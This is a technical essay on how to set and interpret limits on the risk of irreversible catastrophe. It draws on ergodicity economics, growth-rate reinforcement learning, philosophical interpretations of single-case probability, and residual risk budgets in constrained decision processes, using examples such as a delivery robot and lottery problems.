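$$9.1>0.01\,V,\qquad\text{or}\qquad V<910.$$

By taking the direct route, the operator gains 9.1 points now but accepts a 1% risk of losing everything the robot would earn later. If the robot is due to retire after a fixed number of trips, the plan with the highest expected total uses the safe route until 11 trips remain and then switches to the direct route. As in the fishery example, the plan becomes reckless near the end. The switch makes sense only if the robot has no value after its last trip.

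The result also depends on how the operator accounts for time. The direct route takes half as long, so a robot that sets out again immediately can make two direct trips for each safe one. When the routes are compared over equal travel time, the safe route is ahead only from about 1,900 steps. If the operator discounts future points by more than about 8% per trip, the direct route has the higher value even over an endless run.

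In some cases, lifetime expected value does favour near-certain ruin. Suppose that every completed direct trip makes later direct deliveries 2% more valuable. The expected reward is then multiplied by $0.99\times1.02=1.0098$ with each trip, so it grows forever although the robot is certain to be destroyed eventually. By trip 1,000 the average reward is about 1.5 million points per trip, all of it from the one robot in 23,000 still working. An operator who maximises expected points would choose the direct route however many trips were planned.

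This example has both the robot's absorbing state and the coin game's compounding, and here the ergodicity argument identifies a real problem. An operator with one robot may reasonably refuse to base the decision on a one-in-23,000 outcome. But that refusal is a judgement about how much an enormous gain should count, and economists already have a way to express such judgements.

### Growth rates after total loss

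Replacing expected value with a long-run average removes the attraction of these rare fortunes, but it makes all risks of total loss look alike. Suppose that a bet multiplies wealth by 1.5 with probability $1-p$ and wipes it out with probability $p$. The expected logarithmic growth is

$$(1-p)\ln1.5+p\ln0=-\infty$$

for any $p$ above zero. A player who maximises it cannot distinguish a risk of $10^{-9}$ per round from a risk of $10^{-2}$. After 1,000 rounds, the player with the smaller risk has about a one-in-a-million chance of having lost everything. With the larger risk, that chance is above 99.99%.

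The ordinary time average has the same defect when rewards add up. Suppose a robot earns 90 points per trip and survives a billion trips on average. Its long-run average is zero because it is eventually destroyed. An operator who compares only long-run averages would therefore prefer an indestructible robot that earns one point per trip. The limit of zero is correct, but the first robot's average gets close to it only long after the robot and its operator are gone.

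Assigning a tiny amount of wealth to ruin instead of zero makes the growth rate finite, but the ranking of risks then depends on that amount. If ruin leaves one millionth of the player's wealth, a 1% risk of ruin lowers the growth rate by about 0.14 per round, in addition to the lost chance of winning. If it leaves a fraction $10^{-100}$, the reduction is about 2.3. The coin tosses don't determine which figure is right, so the designer has to decide how bad ruin is before using the growth rate to rank risks.

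### The economists' objections

In expected utility theory, the standard economic model of risky choice, people maximise the average utility of the possible outcomes rather than their average wealth. An outcome's utility is a number that represents how much the person values it. If each additional dollar adds less utility than the one before, the person is averse to risk. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth turns down the coin game, just as someone who maximises growth does.

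Peters recognises that the two methods can lead to the same formula. In his account, the growth rate of a given process is formally identical to the rate of change of a particular utility function. He objects to economists attributing the logarithm to a person's psychology, and derives it instead from the way wealth multiplies. On his view, cautious and bold people may differ more in their circumstances than in their temperament.

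Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reject the premise about parallel worlds. They argue that an expected utility ranks uncertain options for a single decision by one person. Nobody has to receive the average, and there may be no outcome with that exact utility. The classic justifications of the theory by Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and Leonard Savage do not rely on averages over people or over time. Doctor and colleagues add that expected utility theory assumes nothing about ergodicity, while Peters's own method needs an ergodic quantity.

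This is a strong reply to the claim that expected values are meaningless for a single run. The robot's lifetime calculation supports the reply, since the operator learned of the danger from an expected value. The reply doesn't show that average wealth, or average points, is worth maximising, and economists generally don't claim that it is.

Doctor and colleagues also offer a counterexample to growth rates. A person with \$10,000 must choose between two processes that each last three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round and leaves a thousandth of a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 with a probability of 99.99% per round, but otherwise multiplies it by $10^{-200{,}000}$. It leaves \$10 million with a probability of about 99.97%. In powers of ten, the expected growth per round is −3 for A and

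$$0.9999\times1-0.0001\times200{,}000\approx-19$$

for B. A person who maximises the growth rate would therefore choose certain poverty over a near-certain fortune.

Peters and Gell-Mann consider it a mistake to treat a bet as if it had no future, but they say that their methods are not developed for a coin toss after which the player drops dead. A game that ends after three rounds is close to that exception, since the disaster in process B happens about once in 10,000 rounds. The counterexample shows that a growth rate can mislead over a short run, even if it is correct for an endless one. Before using a growth rate, a designer therefore has to know how long the system will run. An irreversible failure makes this harder, because the length of the run then depends on the policy.

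Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, compares the two approaches in a portfolio problem. An investor puts a fraction $\theta$ of wealth into a risky asset with expected return $\mu$ and volatility $\sigma$, and the rest into a safe asset with return $r$. Maximising long-run growth and maximising expected utility give, respectively,

$$\theta=\frac{\mu-r}{\sigma^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\theta=\frac{\mu-r}{\gamma\sigma^2},$$

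where $\gamma$ measures the investor's aversion to risk in a common family of utility functions. The answers agree when $\gamma=1$, which is logarithmic utility. If the risky asset returns five percentage points more than the safe one and has a volatility of 20%, the growth rule tells every investor to borrow and hold 125% of their wealth in the risky asset. An investor with $\gamma=3$ would hold about 42%.

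Toda does not regard this difference as a refutation, because it will not persuade anyone who already rejects expected utility theory. He objects that ergodicity economics makes few testable predictions. He describes an investor who lives for three periods, receives an income, and decides how much to consume and invest in each period. He says he sees no answer to this problem from the growth-rate approach. This is a fair criticism of the approach's scope, but the charge of pseudoscience goes further than his evidence, since he accepts that the portfolio rule can be tested.

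Peters also cites an experimental test. Neuroscientists in Copenhagen gave participants about \$150 in each of two settings and asked them to make 312 choices between gambles per setting. The gambles added or subtracted fixed sums in one setting and changed wealth by a percentage in the other. For example, a participant in the percentage setting might choose between a coin toss for a 100% gain or a 70% loss and a coin toss for a 30% gain or a 20% loss. The first gamble has the higher average return, but repeating it shrinks wealth over time, while repeating the second makes wealth grow. If people's attitudes to risk are fixed, they should apply the same utility function in both settings. The participants were more cautious when gains and losses multiplied, as Peters's theory predicts.

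Doctor and colleagues dispute this interpretation. The experimenters paid out on only 10 randomly selected rounds and replaced sequences that would have taken the payment outside a range of about \$0 to \$560, so wealth did not grow purely multiplicatively. Participants also found it harder to estimate the consequences of percentage changes, and people tend to avoid gambles whose odds they cannot judge. Either factor could have made them more cautious. The experiment tests how people choose, so even a clear result would not settle which objective a designer should give a machine.

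The dispute continued in *Econ Journal Watch* in 2023. In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth optimisation with a new metaphysical justification. They argue that growth optimisation is always incompatible with expected utility theory, and that no general theory of decisions under uncertainty can leave out psychology. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues answer in *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"* that Ford and Kay wrongly assume that ergodicity economics applies only where no measurable uncertainty remains. They say the uncertainty is in fact large, and point to laboratory experiments in which ergodicity economics and expected utility theory make different predictions.

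The coin game helps explain why the two sides could disagree about uncertainty. After 10,000 tosses, the average growth rate per toss is almost certainly close to −0.053, with a standard deviation of 0.005. But the logarithm of wealth has a standard deviation of 46, so two players' fortunes can easily differ by a factor of more than $10^{20}$. As the game goes on, the growth rate becomes more certain but the outcome becomes less certain. The outcome matters more for a safety limit, because a catastrophe happens to a particular system at a particular time.

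### Learning methods based on growth

Reinforcement learning researchers have used the idea to design new training objectives. In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) let a learner decide what fraction of its wealth to stake on each toss of the coin game. Staking everything maximises the mean, while staking 25% maximises growth, typically at about 0.6% per toss. They trained a widely used algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, for 100,000 episodes, once with ordinary rewards and once with changes in the logarithm of wealth as the reward. They then ran each trained policy 100 times for 1,000 tosses, starting with a wealth of 100.

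| Training signal | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in the logarithm of wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |

The logarithm made a very large difference to the typical run, although a constant 25% stake would have had a median of about 49,800. The mean for ordinary rewards was low partly because the sample was small. When Baumann and colleagues ran the policy trained on ordinary rewards a million times, its mean rose to about 48,010, although few runs came near that figure. The logarithmic policy had a mean of 15,883 in its 100 runs.

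The logarithm suits the coin game because the game's gains multiply in a known way. For unfamiliar tasks, Baumann and colleagues estimate a transformation from data by measuring how reward size varies with the return collected so far. Training with this transformation also improved performance in two standard simulations, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a robot arm to a target. The method needs a complete record of returns before learning the transformation, so only some kinds of algorithm can use it.

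Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, avoid this step by adding an estimate of the growth rate directly to the usual objective. A parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets the weight of each part:

$$(1-\lambda)\,R_\pi+\lambda\,G_\pi,$$

where $R_\pi$ is the usual objective, the expected discounted reward under policy $\pi$, and $G_\pi$ is the long-run growth rate under the same policy. The algorithm estimates growth by adding up the rewards in a short window of $N$ steps and taking the $N$th root, with the sign preserved so that losses count as losses. In a simulated Moon landing, every nonzero value of $\lambda$ that they tested improved on the standard method. In the pole-balancing task most values did. The median score rose in both tasks, and so did the mean.

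A third method changes the training episodes instead of the rewards. The learner faces the same choice several times in one episode, and each result multiplies the wealth it carries into the next choice. Baumann and colleagues (2026) report that this makes the learner switch from a risky option to a safe one closer to the point that maximises growth. If the risky option has the coin game's payoffs and the safe option leaves wealth unchanged, a learner that maximises the mean gambles until the probability of losing exceeds 55.6%, while one that maximises growth stops at 44.3%. If losing wiped out all its wealth, the thresholds would be 33.3% and zero.

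The experiments do not test that last case. A player in the coin game always keeps some wealth, and in the simulations a fallen pole or a crashed lander only ends the current training episode, after which another begins. Sheng and Baumann's theory assumes that the system can get from every state to every other, which rules out a robot that can be destroyed for good. Baumann and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that researchers have applied all three methods only to relatively simple tasks, and that there is still no good measure of how far a task departs from ergodicity.

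## What a probability means for an event that cannot be repeated

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, in *The Doctrine of Chances* (1878), imagined a person who must draw one card from either of two packs. The first pack holds 25 red cards and one black card, and the second holds 25 black cards and one red card. A red card brings eternal happiness and a black card eternal woe, so the person will never draw again. Peirce thought it folly to deny that the person should prefer the first pack. Yet his theory gave no obvious reason for the preference, because he defined probability as the proportion of successes in a long run of similar cases. A single draw is either red or black and has no such proportion.

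A limit on irreversible failure raises the same difficulty. The claim "The chance of catastrophe in this episode is at most one in a million" is about a single episode, which either ends in catastrophe or does not. *The short run*, a later discussion of the puzzle, says that unless we solve it, we cannot explain why probabilities should guide practical decisions at all.

### Peirce's unlimited community

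Peirce argued that even over a lifetime a person runs only a finite number of risks, so the overall result need not match the probabilities. Playing longer does not help a gambler, because anyone who plays long enough eventually loses everything. Peirce thought the same would happen to insurance companies, and that the usual calculation of their expected profit leaves this out.

Peirce answered that a person can reason logically only by caring about an unlimited community, whose risks never end. The person should choose the mostly red pack because the community's members will do better if they all follow the same rule. Peirce gave the example of a soldier who runs to scale a wall, knowing that he will probably be shot but that the fort will fall if the whole regiment runs forward. Someone who lacks the soldier's courage can still see that his reasoning is sound, and copy his choice.

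Hilary Putnam, in *Rationality in Decision Theory and in Ethics*, finds this impossible to believe. He would choose the good pack primarily to escape his own woe, without thinking of the benefit to other people. He adds that if long-run success were the only reason to be reasonable, people would have less and less reason to be so as they neared death. Answering that the good pack will probably bring happiness doesn't help, because the puzzle is why anyone should expect what is probable. Borrowing Wittgenstein's phrase "This is where my spade is turned," Putnam concludes that people have a primitive obligation to be reasonable, which they cannot derive from anything else.

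Putnam is surely right about the motive. Peirce's answer has a further weakness, because a community can outlive one unlucky member, but if the failure ends the community, nobody is left to benefit from the long run. Peirce saw no reason to think that humanity would last forever, and asked only that people hope it would.

Putnam acknowledges that his answer is limited because the person in the puzzle already knows the probabilities. Nobody knows the corresponding probabilities for a deployed system.

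### Four readings of "one in a million"

| Reading | What would make the claim true | What could count against it | If the first failure ends the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual frequency | At most one in a million actual episodes of this kind ends in catastrophe. | A higher share in the full count | One system's record holds at most one failure, as its last entry. |
| Hypothetical frequency | In an endless series of such episodes, the share would settle at or below one in a million. | Strictly, no finite record | The series has to include imagined restarts. |
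| Propensity | The set-up has a tendency of at most this strength to produce catastrophe. | Evidence about how the system works, or a catastrophe | The claim still makes sense, because one trial can have a tendency. |
| Justified degree of belief | The evidence supports a confidence of at most one in a million that catastrophe will occur. | New evidence, or an error in the assessment | The claim still makes sense, because it needs no series. |

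### Frequencies, actual and imagined

Suppose that a system has a constant hazard of exactly one in a million. It has a 63% chance of failing before its millionth episode, and its final record will then show a frequency above the limit that it in fact met. On average, too, the final frequency overstates the hazard. If $p$ is the hazard and $T$ the episode in which catastrophe strikes, the frequency in the finished record is $1/T$, and

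$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\right]=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^{n-1}p}{n}=\frac{p}{1-p}\,\ln\frac{1}{p}.$$

For the delivery robot on the direct route, with a hazard of 1%, this average is 4.7%. The average is higher than the hazard because a robot destroyed on its first trip has an observed failure rate of 100%. An operator who runs a thousand robots until all are destroyed can remove the bias by dividing total losses by total trips, which gives about 1%. But this requires many separate robots, and a failure that destroys the whole fleet at once leaves only one record.

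Hájek (1996), in *“Mises redux” — Redux*, argues more generally against defining probability as actual frequency. A coin tossed once and then melted down has a heads frequency of 0 or 1, even though the result need not have been certain. Pruss (2012), in *Defending infinitary frequentism from some arguments*, adds that finite counts yield only ratios of whole numbers, while quantum physics also uses irrational probabilities.

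Many frequentists therefore turn to an imagined series. Hájek's *Fifteen arguments against hypothetical frequentism* examines the version in which a probability is the value that the frequency would approach if there were infinitely many cases. Taken literally, this definition fails for a catastrophe. An infinite series of episodes of one system contains no catastrophe, because a catastrophe would have ended the series, so the frequency of catastrophes is zero however dangerous the system is. A series that contains a catastrophe is finite and has no limiting frequency. The frequentist has to imagine that something restores the system after each failure, as a simulator does in training. If the catastrophe ends all episodes of value everywhere, the frequentist has to imagine the whole world being restored infinitely many times.

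Hájek has objections that apply even to coins. A fair coin tossed forever could land heads every time. This has probability zero but is still possible, so the frequency of heads is not guaranteed to approach one half. The limit also depends on the order of the cases. Suppose the share of catastrophes in an endless series of episodes approaches one in a million. The series then contains infinitely many catastrophes and infinitely many safe episodes, so it could be reordered with a catastrophe after every two safe episodes. No episode would be left out, but the share of catastrophes would now approach one third.

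Pruss wants to save a version of the infinite approach, but he finds fourteen of Hájek's fifteen arguments against the standard version strong. *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations* (2022) answers Hájek by treating the imagined frequencies as approximate descriptions. This may suit a coin that people toss thousands of times better than a series that stops at its first failure, which offers much less to approximate.

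### Propensities

A propensity is a physical tendency of a set-up to produce a certain outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) opens with several everyday claims, including that a radium atom has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying in one year. On the propensity reading, this is a fact about each atom and would hold even if the universe contained only one radium atom.

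Peirce came closer to this view late in life. In *Lowell Lecture VI* (1903), he still held that the doctrine of chances could not support sound inferences about single cases. In later remarks, reprinted in 1978 as *Notes on the Doctrine of Chances*, he described a "would-be" as something like a habit and denied that even an endless series of acts amounts to a would-be.

Levy (2006), in *Baumann on the Monty Hall problem and single-case probabilities*, argues that the setup of a single game explains the long-run frequency, rather than the reverse, as frequentists hold. Suppose a king and two queens lie face down, and a player picks a card. Over many games, the player picks the king about a third of the time because one card in three is a king in every game. Levy calls this setup the causal structure of the single game.

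This explains why the frequency is stable, which a frequentist has to accept without explanation. But Levy's causal structure includes the player's ignorance of which card is the king. Someone who had peeked would give the middle card a probability of either 0 or 1, although the cards on the table would be the same. Levy's probability therefore depends partly on what the player knows. Software raises the same issue, because an ordinary program either fails or does not once its inputs and its seed, the number from which it generates its random choices, are fixed. A one-in-a-million propensity to fail has to belong to the wider set-up that supplies the inputs.

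Propensities also fit awkwardly with reasoning from effects back to causes. Ordinary probability theory can give both the probability of a crash given a worn brake and the probability of a worn brake given a crash. Only the first can be a tendency, because the crash did not cause the wear. *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* (Hájek 2023) reports that the philosopher Donald Gillies denies that this problem, called Humphreys' paradox, forces propensities to follow different mathematical rules from ordinary probabilities.

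### Degrees of belief

A probability can also measure how confident someone is. The usual minimum requirement is that a person's degrees of belief must not commit them to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. This requirement is weak, because two assessors can both meet it even if one puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million and the other at one in ten. A safety limit therefore has to apply to the confidence that the evidence justifies.

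In Peirce's puzzle, the evidence is what the pack contains and that someone has shuffled it. For the delivery robot, it would include brake tests, traffic records and an analysis of how the robot could be destroyed. If an engineer discovers a flaw in the brakes, the justified probability of a crash rises, even though the robot has not changed. A discovery alone can therefore put a system over its limit. This gives an operator a reason not to look for flaws, but an operator who has not looked has no grounds for claiming a probability as low as one in a million.

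Betting is also the standard way to measure degrees of belief, but it works badly for the worst outcomes because nobody can collect on a bet that the world will end.

### One run, three frequencies

A frequency depends on which cases are counted. A hypothetical software agent works for many customers and, very rarely, destroys a customer's records beyond recovery. The failure ends that customer's deployment but leaves the others running, so the operator can count such failures. Some runs have tool access, meaning the agent can execute commands as well as produce text. The next run will have tool access and use the newest version of the agent.

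| Class of past runs | Runs | Failures | Failures per million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10,000,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Runs with tool access | 1,000,000 | 9 | 9 |
| Runs of the newest version | 200,000 | 0 | 0 |

The next run belongs to all three classes, and its estimated risk depends on which one is used, which is known as the reference-class problem. With a limit of one in a million, the estimate exactly meets the limit using the first class, exceeds it ninefold using the second, and is well within it using the third.

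The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That rules out the class of all runs but does not settle the choice between runs of the newest version and runs with tool access, since neither class contains the other. Runs of the newest version with tool access form a narrower class than either, but there may be only a few thousand of them. If the operator keeps adding details, such as the customer, the task and the hour, the class eventually contains only the next run, and the frequency of failure in it will be 0 or 1.

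The other readings have the same problem in a different form. The propensity reading requires deciding which features belong to the set-up, and the justified-belief reading requires taking all the relevant evidence into account. Hájek remarks that it is unclear what is relevant without already appealing to probabilities. In the example, tool access seems relevant because nine of the ten failures involved it, and because an agent that can execute commands has more ways to destroy records. Whether the newest version is safer depends on what the developers changed. An operator who can choose the class after seeing the table can always report the most favorable figure, so the class for a limit should be fixed in advance.

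### The case for calling such limits meaningless

The sceptic concludes from this that a probability has no meaning for a single case. Peirce says so in the paper that contains the card puzzle. The philosopher Peter Baumann (not the Baumann of the ergodicity papers) uses the Monty Hall game to defend a similar view. A host hides a car behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door, the host opens an empty one of the other two, and the contestant may then switch to the remaining door. Over many games, switching wins two thirds of the time. Baumann denies that this gives the contestant a reason to switch in a game played only once.

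As Levy presents it, one of Baumann's arguments adds a second player to the Monty Hall problem. If the car is behind door 1, the two players can choose their doors in nine ways, and in seven of these the host can open an empty door that neither has chosen. Switching wins for the first player in four of the seven. If the players have chosen different doors, each would have to give the other's door a probability of 4/7, although they have the same information and the two probabilities must add up to 1. Baumann concludes from this contradiction that probabilities don't apply to a single game.

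Levy replies that when the players have chosen different doors, each of the two doors has a probability of one half, and a count of the cases supports this. In three of the seven cases both players chose the same door, and switching wins in two of them. In the other four they chose different doors, and switching also wins in two. The figure of 4/7 combines both kinds of game, but the players can see which kind they are in. Baumann's paradox comes from a badly chosen reference class and gives no reason to abandon single-case probability.

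Levy also misreports Putnam, who wrote that acting on the probabilities is the only rational thing to do, even in a situation that will never recur. Levy attributes to him the opposite view, that neither choice is more rational when a game is played only once. Levy closes with a weaker argument, that the best strategy for a series of similar occasions is also the best on each of them. The delivery robot is a counterexample, because its best route for a single trip is not its best route for 100. The principle can hold only if trips with different numbers of deliveries remaining do not count as similar.

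The strongest evidence against the sceptic is that a single-case probability can change what a sensible person does. Suppose the robot can expect to earn another 5,000 points if it survives the next trip. An operator who believes the direct route carries a 1% risk of destruction should choose the safe route, which is better whenever the robot's expected future earnings exceed 910 points. If the operator believes the risk is one in a million, that threshold rises to nearly 10 million points, and the direct route is better. The operator's belief about the risk therefore affects the choice even if the robot makes only one such trip.

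No record of outcomes can directly confirm a limit on the probability of an irreversible catastrophe, since any inference from a failure-free record needs further assumptions. A catastrophe is strong evidence against the limit, but it comes too late to protect the system. Suppose an assessor was 99.9% confident that the probability of catastrophe was one in a million, and thought the only alternative was 1%. A catastrophe is 10,000 times as probable under the alternative, so if one occurred, the assessor's confidence in the original figure should fall to about 9%, though that figure may still have been correct.

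An assessor's probabilities can be checked less directly by comparing them with outcomes across many unrelated systems. Suppose an engineer has certified a thousand systems as each having a one-in-a-million chance of failure, and two have failed. The engineer has very probably been overconfident, because if the figures were right and the failures independent, the chance of two or more failures would be only about one in two million. A record with no failures would be far less informative, because even if the true risk were ten times the certified figure, there would be a 99% chance that all thousand systems survived.

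## What remains of a risk limit after a risk has been survived

An operator sets a 1% limit on the probability that a system will ever end in catastrophe. The system then survives an episode with a 0.5% risk. The operator might conclude that about half of the limit is gone, or that the whole 1% is available again because nothing happened. Operations researchers encountered the same problem in the 1990s, in decision processes that involve no catastrophe.

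### A branch that can no longer occur

In *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), Haviv showed that a limit on an average can make the best plan look wrong partway through. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) work through the example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. A coin toss determines where the system starts. If it lands heads, the system enters a closed class, where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. If it lands tails, there is a choice between option A, which pays \$10 per step, and option B, which pays \$20 per step but puts the system in bad states 10% of the time. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%.

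For an operator planning before the toss, option B has an expected share of

$$0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.1=0.15,$$

which is over the limit, so the plan has to be option A. An operator who starts at the choice sees a share of 0.1, which is within the limit, and takes option B. Both operators have the same options with the same consequences. The limit forbids option B to one of them only because a coin that came up tails could have come up heads.

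This conflicts with Bellman's principle of optimality, on which dynamic programming relies. According to the principle, a plan that is best from the start is also best from every later state it can reach. Chong and colleagues answer that the plan is still best at the later state, but for a problem with a different limit. Because the heads branch exceeds the original limit by 0.075, the equally probable tails branch has to stay 0.075 below it, which leaves a residual limit of 0.05. Option A is the right choice under this residual limit.

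### The lottery winner

A residual limit can also be far too loose. In another example from Chong and colleagues, a person wants the expected share of time spent broke to be at most 30%. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, the person wins a lottery and can either save the money or squander it. A person who doesn't win can buy a yacht, which leads to a share of 0.4, or go without, which leads to 0.2. If the person plans to go without, the limit on the winner's share $w$ is

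$$w\le\frac{0.3-0.2\,(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}=0.2+\frac{0.1}{\varepsilon}.$$

At even odds, the winner may be broke 40% of the time. At a 1 in 100 chance of winning, the formula gives 1,020%, which is no limit because nobody can be broke more than 100% of the time. Chong and colleagues calculate that squandering is the best choice whenever the probability of winning is below 1/11. Their threshold is cautious, because the formula already reaches 100% at 1/8. The limit disappears because winning is too improbable to move the average, not because winning makes squandering any safer.

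### Time consistency

Researchers discuss such cases in terms of time consistency, but they use the term in two ways. Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022), in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, call a plan time consistent if the decision-maker never has reason to revise it later. Shapiro (2008), in *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming*, requires that decisions not depend on scenarios the decision-maker already knows cannot happen. Maximising an expected total without any limit satisfies both definitions, but a residual limit satisfies only the first. The operator who accepts 0.05 has no reason to abandon option A, but that figure comes from a branch that is now impossible.

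*A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) gives an example of how odd a time-inconsistent plan can look. A project costs either 0 or 10 in its first stage, with equal probability, and 10 in its second. The total is 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. If the limit on variance is below 25, the planner can comply by paying 20 in the second stage whenever the first stage was free. The total is then always 20 and the variance is zero, but a planner whose first stage was free wastes the 10 saved.

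This doesn't make consistency compulsory. Shapiro points out that people can carry out an inconsistent plan, and *Risk averse stochastic programming* (2018) finds that time consistency conflicts with several desirable classical properties of risk measures.

A planner can restore consistency, in the sense of Carpentier and colleagues, by keeping track of more information. *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (2010) did this for a limit on the probability of a bad final state, but the planner had to track the whole probability distribution of the system's state, which is usually impractical to compute. Carpentier and colleagues replace the distribution with one extra number for each limit, the current allowance. At each step, the planner can raise the allowance on some branches and lower it on others, as long as the average allowance stays the same. Every run must end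 within its own allowance.

Chow and Pavone call a similar quantity the "risk-to-go" and apply it to a version of the lottery in which the probability of winning is 10%, squandering leads to certain bankruptcy, and the limit on the probability of bankruptcy is 30%. They report that the best consistent plan is to save whether or not one wins, with an average enjoyment of 12 units. By their own figures, however, squandering after a win and saving after a loss gives an average enjoyment of 14, and the probability of bankruptcy is $0.1\times1+0.9\times0.2=0.28$, which is within the limit. Tracking the allowance makes the plan consistent but still allows the winner to squander everything.

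### Limits on each run and limits on each decision

Haviv's own remedy was a sample-path constraint, which every possible run must meet separately. A policy meets such a constraint from the start if and only if it meets it from every state it can reach, so early and late plans no longer conflict. In the lottery example, the winner is not allowed to squander the money, whatever the odds. Chong and colleagues describe a variant in which everyone decides whether to buy the yacht after the draw. Under a sample-path constraint, only the winner can buy it, which is what most people would advise.

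The remedy fails in the example that prompted it. Half of all runs enter the class with a share of 0.2 whatever the operator does, so no policy keeps every run below 0.125. Ross and Varadarajan had studied sample-path constraints some years earlier. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* shows that nearly optimal policies exist when some policy can lead from any state to any other. This result does not cover the coin-toss process, because nothing leads out of the heads branch. *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* covers processes with several closed classes, but its result holds only if at least one policy meets the constraint.

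Chong and colleagues propose limiting only what the present decision controls. For some processes, a sample-path constraint is equivalent to a set of limits in expectation, one for each closed class. The designer can drop the limits on classes that the decision cannot affect. After tails, the heads branch can no longer be reached, so the limit of 0.125 applies only to options A and B, and the operator may take option B.

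| Limit | Option B after tails | Squandering after an unlikely win |
|---|---|---|
| Residual limit from the original plan | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Full limit, applied afresh at the later state | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Sample-path constraint | No policy complies | Forbidden |
| Limit only on what the decision controls | Permitted | Forbidden |

The proposal gives the sensible answer in both examples, but with option B the expected share of time in bad states for the whole process is 0.15, so a designer who wanted 0.125 overall does not get it. Chong and colleagues hold that a limit stated at the start is misplaced even if the operator can influence the odds of the toss, because it doesn't reflect the effects of the later choice. They seem to overlook that an operator who can decide whether to start the process at all has some control over every branch, and that 0.15 is the relevant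 figure for that decision.

### The residual limit for a catastrophe

If heads leads to a catastrophe, the long-run share of time spent in bad states in that branch is 1 rather than 0.2. Anyone who asks what remains of the limit must be in the other branch.

Let $D$ be the lifetime budget, $s$ the probability of catastrophe in the episodes that the system has already survived, and $r$ the probability of catastrophe in everything still to come. The system can fail later only if it has survived so far, so the total is

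$$s+(1-s)\,r\le D,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad r\le\frac{D-s}{1-s}.$$

*Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* (2023), a paper on planning for autonomous vehicles, calculates risk by the same rule. The risk from a given state onwards is the risk in that state plus the probability of surviving it times the average risk in the states that follow. The formula also fits the moving allowance of Carpentier and colleagues, which jumps to 1 if a catastrophe happens, with probability $s$, and otherwise falls to $r$, so its average is still $D$.

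With $D=1\%$ and $s=0.5\%$, the remaining risk may be at most 0.5025%. This is slightly more than the difference of 0.5%, because only 99.5% of runs reach the remaining risk. The gap is wider for large risks. With a limit of 50% and a survived risk of 40%, the remaining risk may be at most 16.7% rather than 10%. If $s$ equals $D$, the remaining risk must be zero.

Suppose the delivery robot has a lifetime budget of 10%, and its operator wants to use the direct route as early and as often as the budget permits. Ten direct trips have a total risk of 9.6% and eleven have 10.5%, so the operator plans ten and then switches to the safe route. After five direct trips, $s$ is 4.9% and the residual limit is 5.4%. That is enough for five more direct trips but not six, so the operator keeps to the plan. If the operator instead restored the full 10% after every trip, ten more direct trips would always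 be available, and the operator would never switch to the safe route.

The formula gives the same limit for all survivors, but they may be in very different situations. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, study limits on the safety of a whole mission, such as one drive by an autonomous vehicle. Meeting the limit at the start doesn't guarantee any level of safety from a particular later state, because bad luck can bring the system somewhere dangerous. They prove that the plan's safety is conserved only on average. If the mission must be 99% safe and the first half has a risk of 0.5%, the survivors must have an average remaining safety of at least $0.99/0.995$, or 99.4975%, which is equivalent to the residual risk limit of 0.5025%.

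An average over survivors brings back the problem of the lottery winner. Suppose one surviving robot in a hundred finds its road covered in ice. If the plan has the other ninety-nine run no further risk, the robot on the ice may run a 50% risk of destruction, and the lifetime total is still 1%. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) discusses this weakness for systems that cannot observe their state directly and must act on a belief about it. A limit imposed only at the start of the plan combines runs that lead to very different beliefs. Imposing a limit again at every later belief would protect the robot on the ice. But if every action available to that robot is dangerous, no plan will comply, as with the sample-path constraint after heads.

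### A limit renewed after each survival

A rule that permits a 1% risk every year, however many years have passed safely, has a very different total from a lifetime limit of 1%. Over 30 years, the probability of catastrophe is

$$1-0.99^{30}\approx26\%.$$

Wang and Gros provide a way to see where the other 25 percentage points come from. Their controller makes a new plan at every step, using what it has learned about its current state. The new plan must retain at least a fraction $\gamma_k$ of the remaining safety that the old plan would have had from there. If the first plan is safe with probability $S_0$, the whole mission of $N$ steps is safe with probability at least

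$$S_0\,\gamma_1\gamma_2\cdots\gamma_{N-1}.$$

If every $\gamma_k$ equals 1, revising the plan does not reduce safety, and the controller can always comply by keeping the old plan.

Now suppose the operator plans to run the full 1% risk in the first year and then retire the system. After a safe year, the remaining safety under this plan is 100%, since a retired system runs no risk. If the operator renews the limit instead, the remaining safety falls to 99%, so $\gamma_1=0.99$. After 29 such reviews, the overall safety is $0.99\times0.99^{29}$, or 74%. Each review replaces a plan that met the 1% limit with one that, counted from the first year, does not, even though the review appears to apply that limit.

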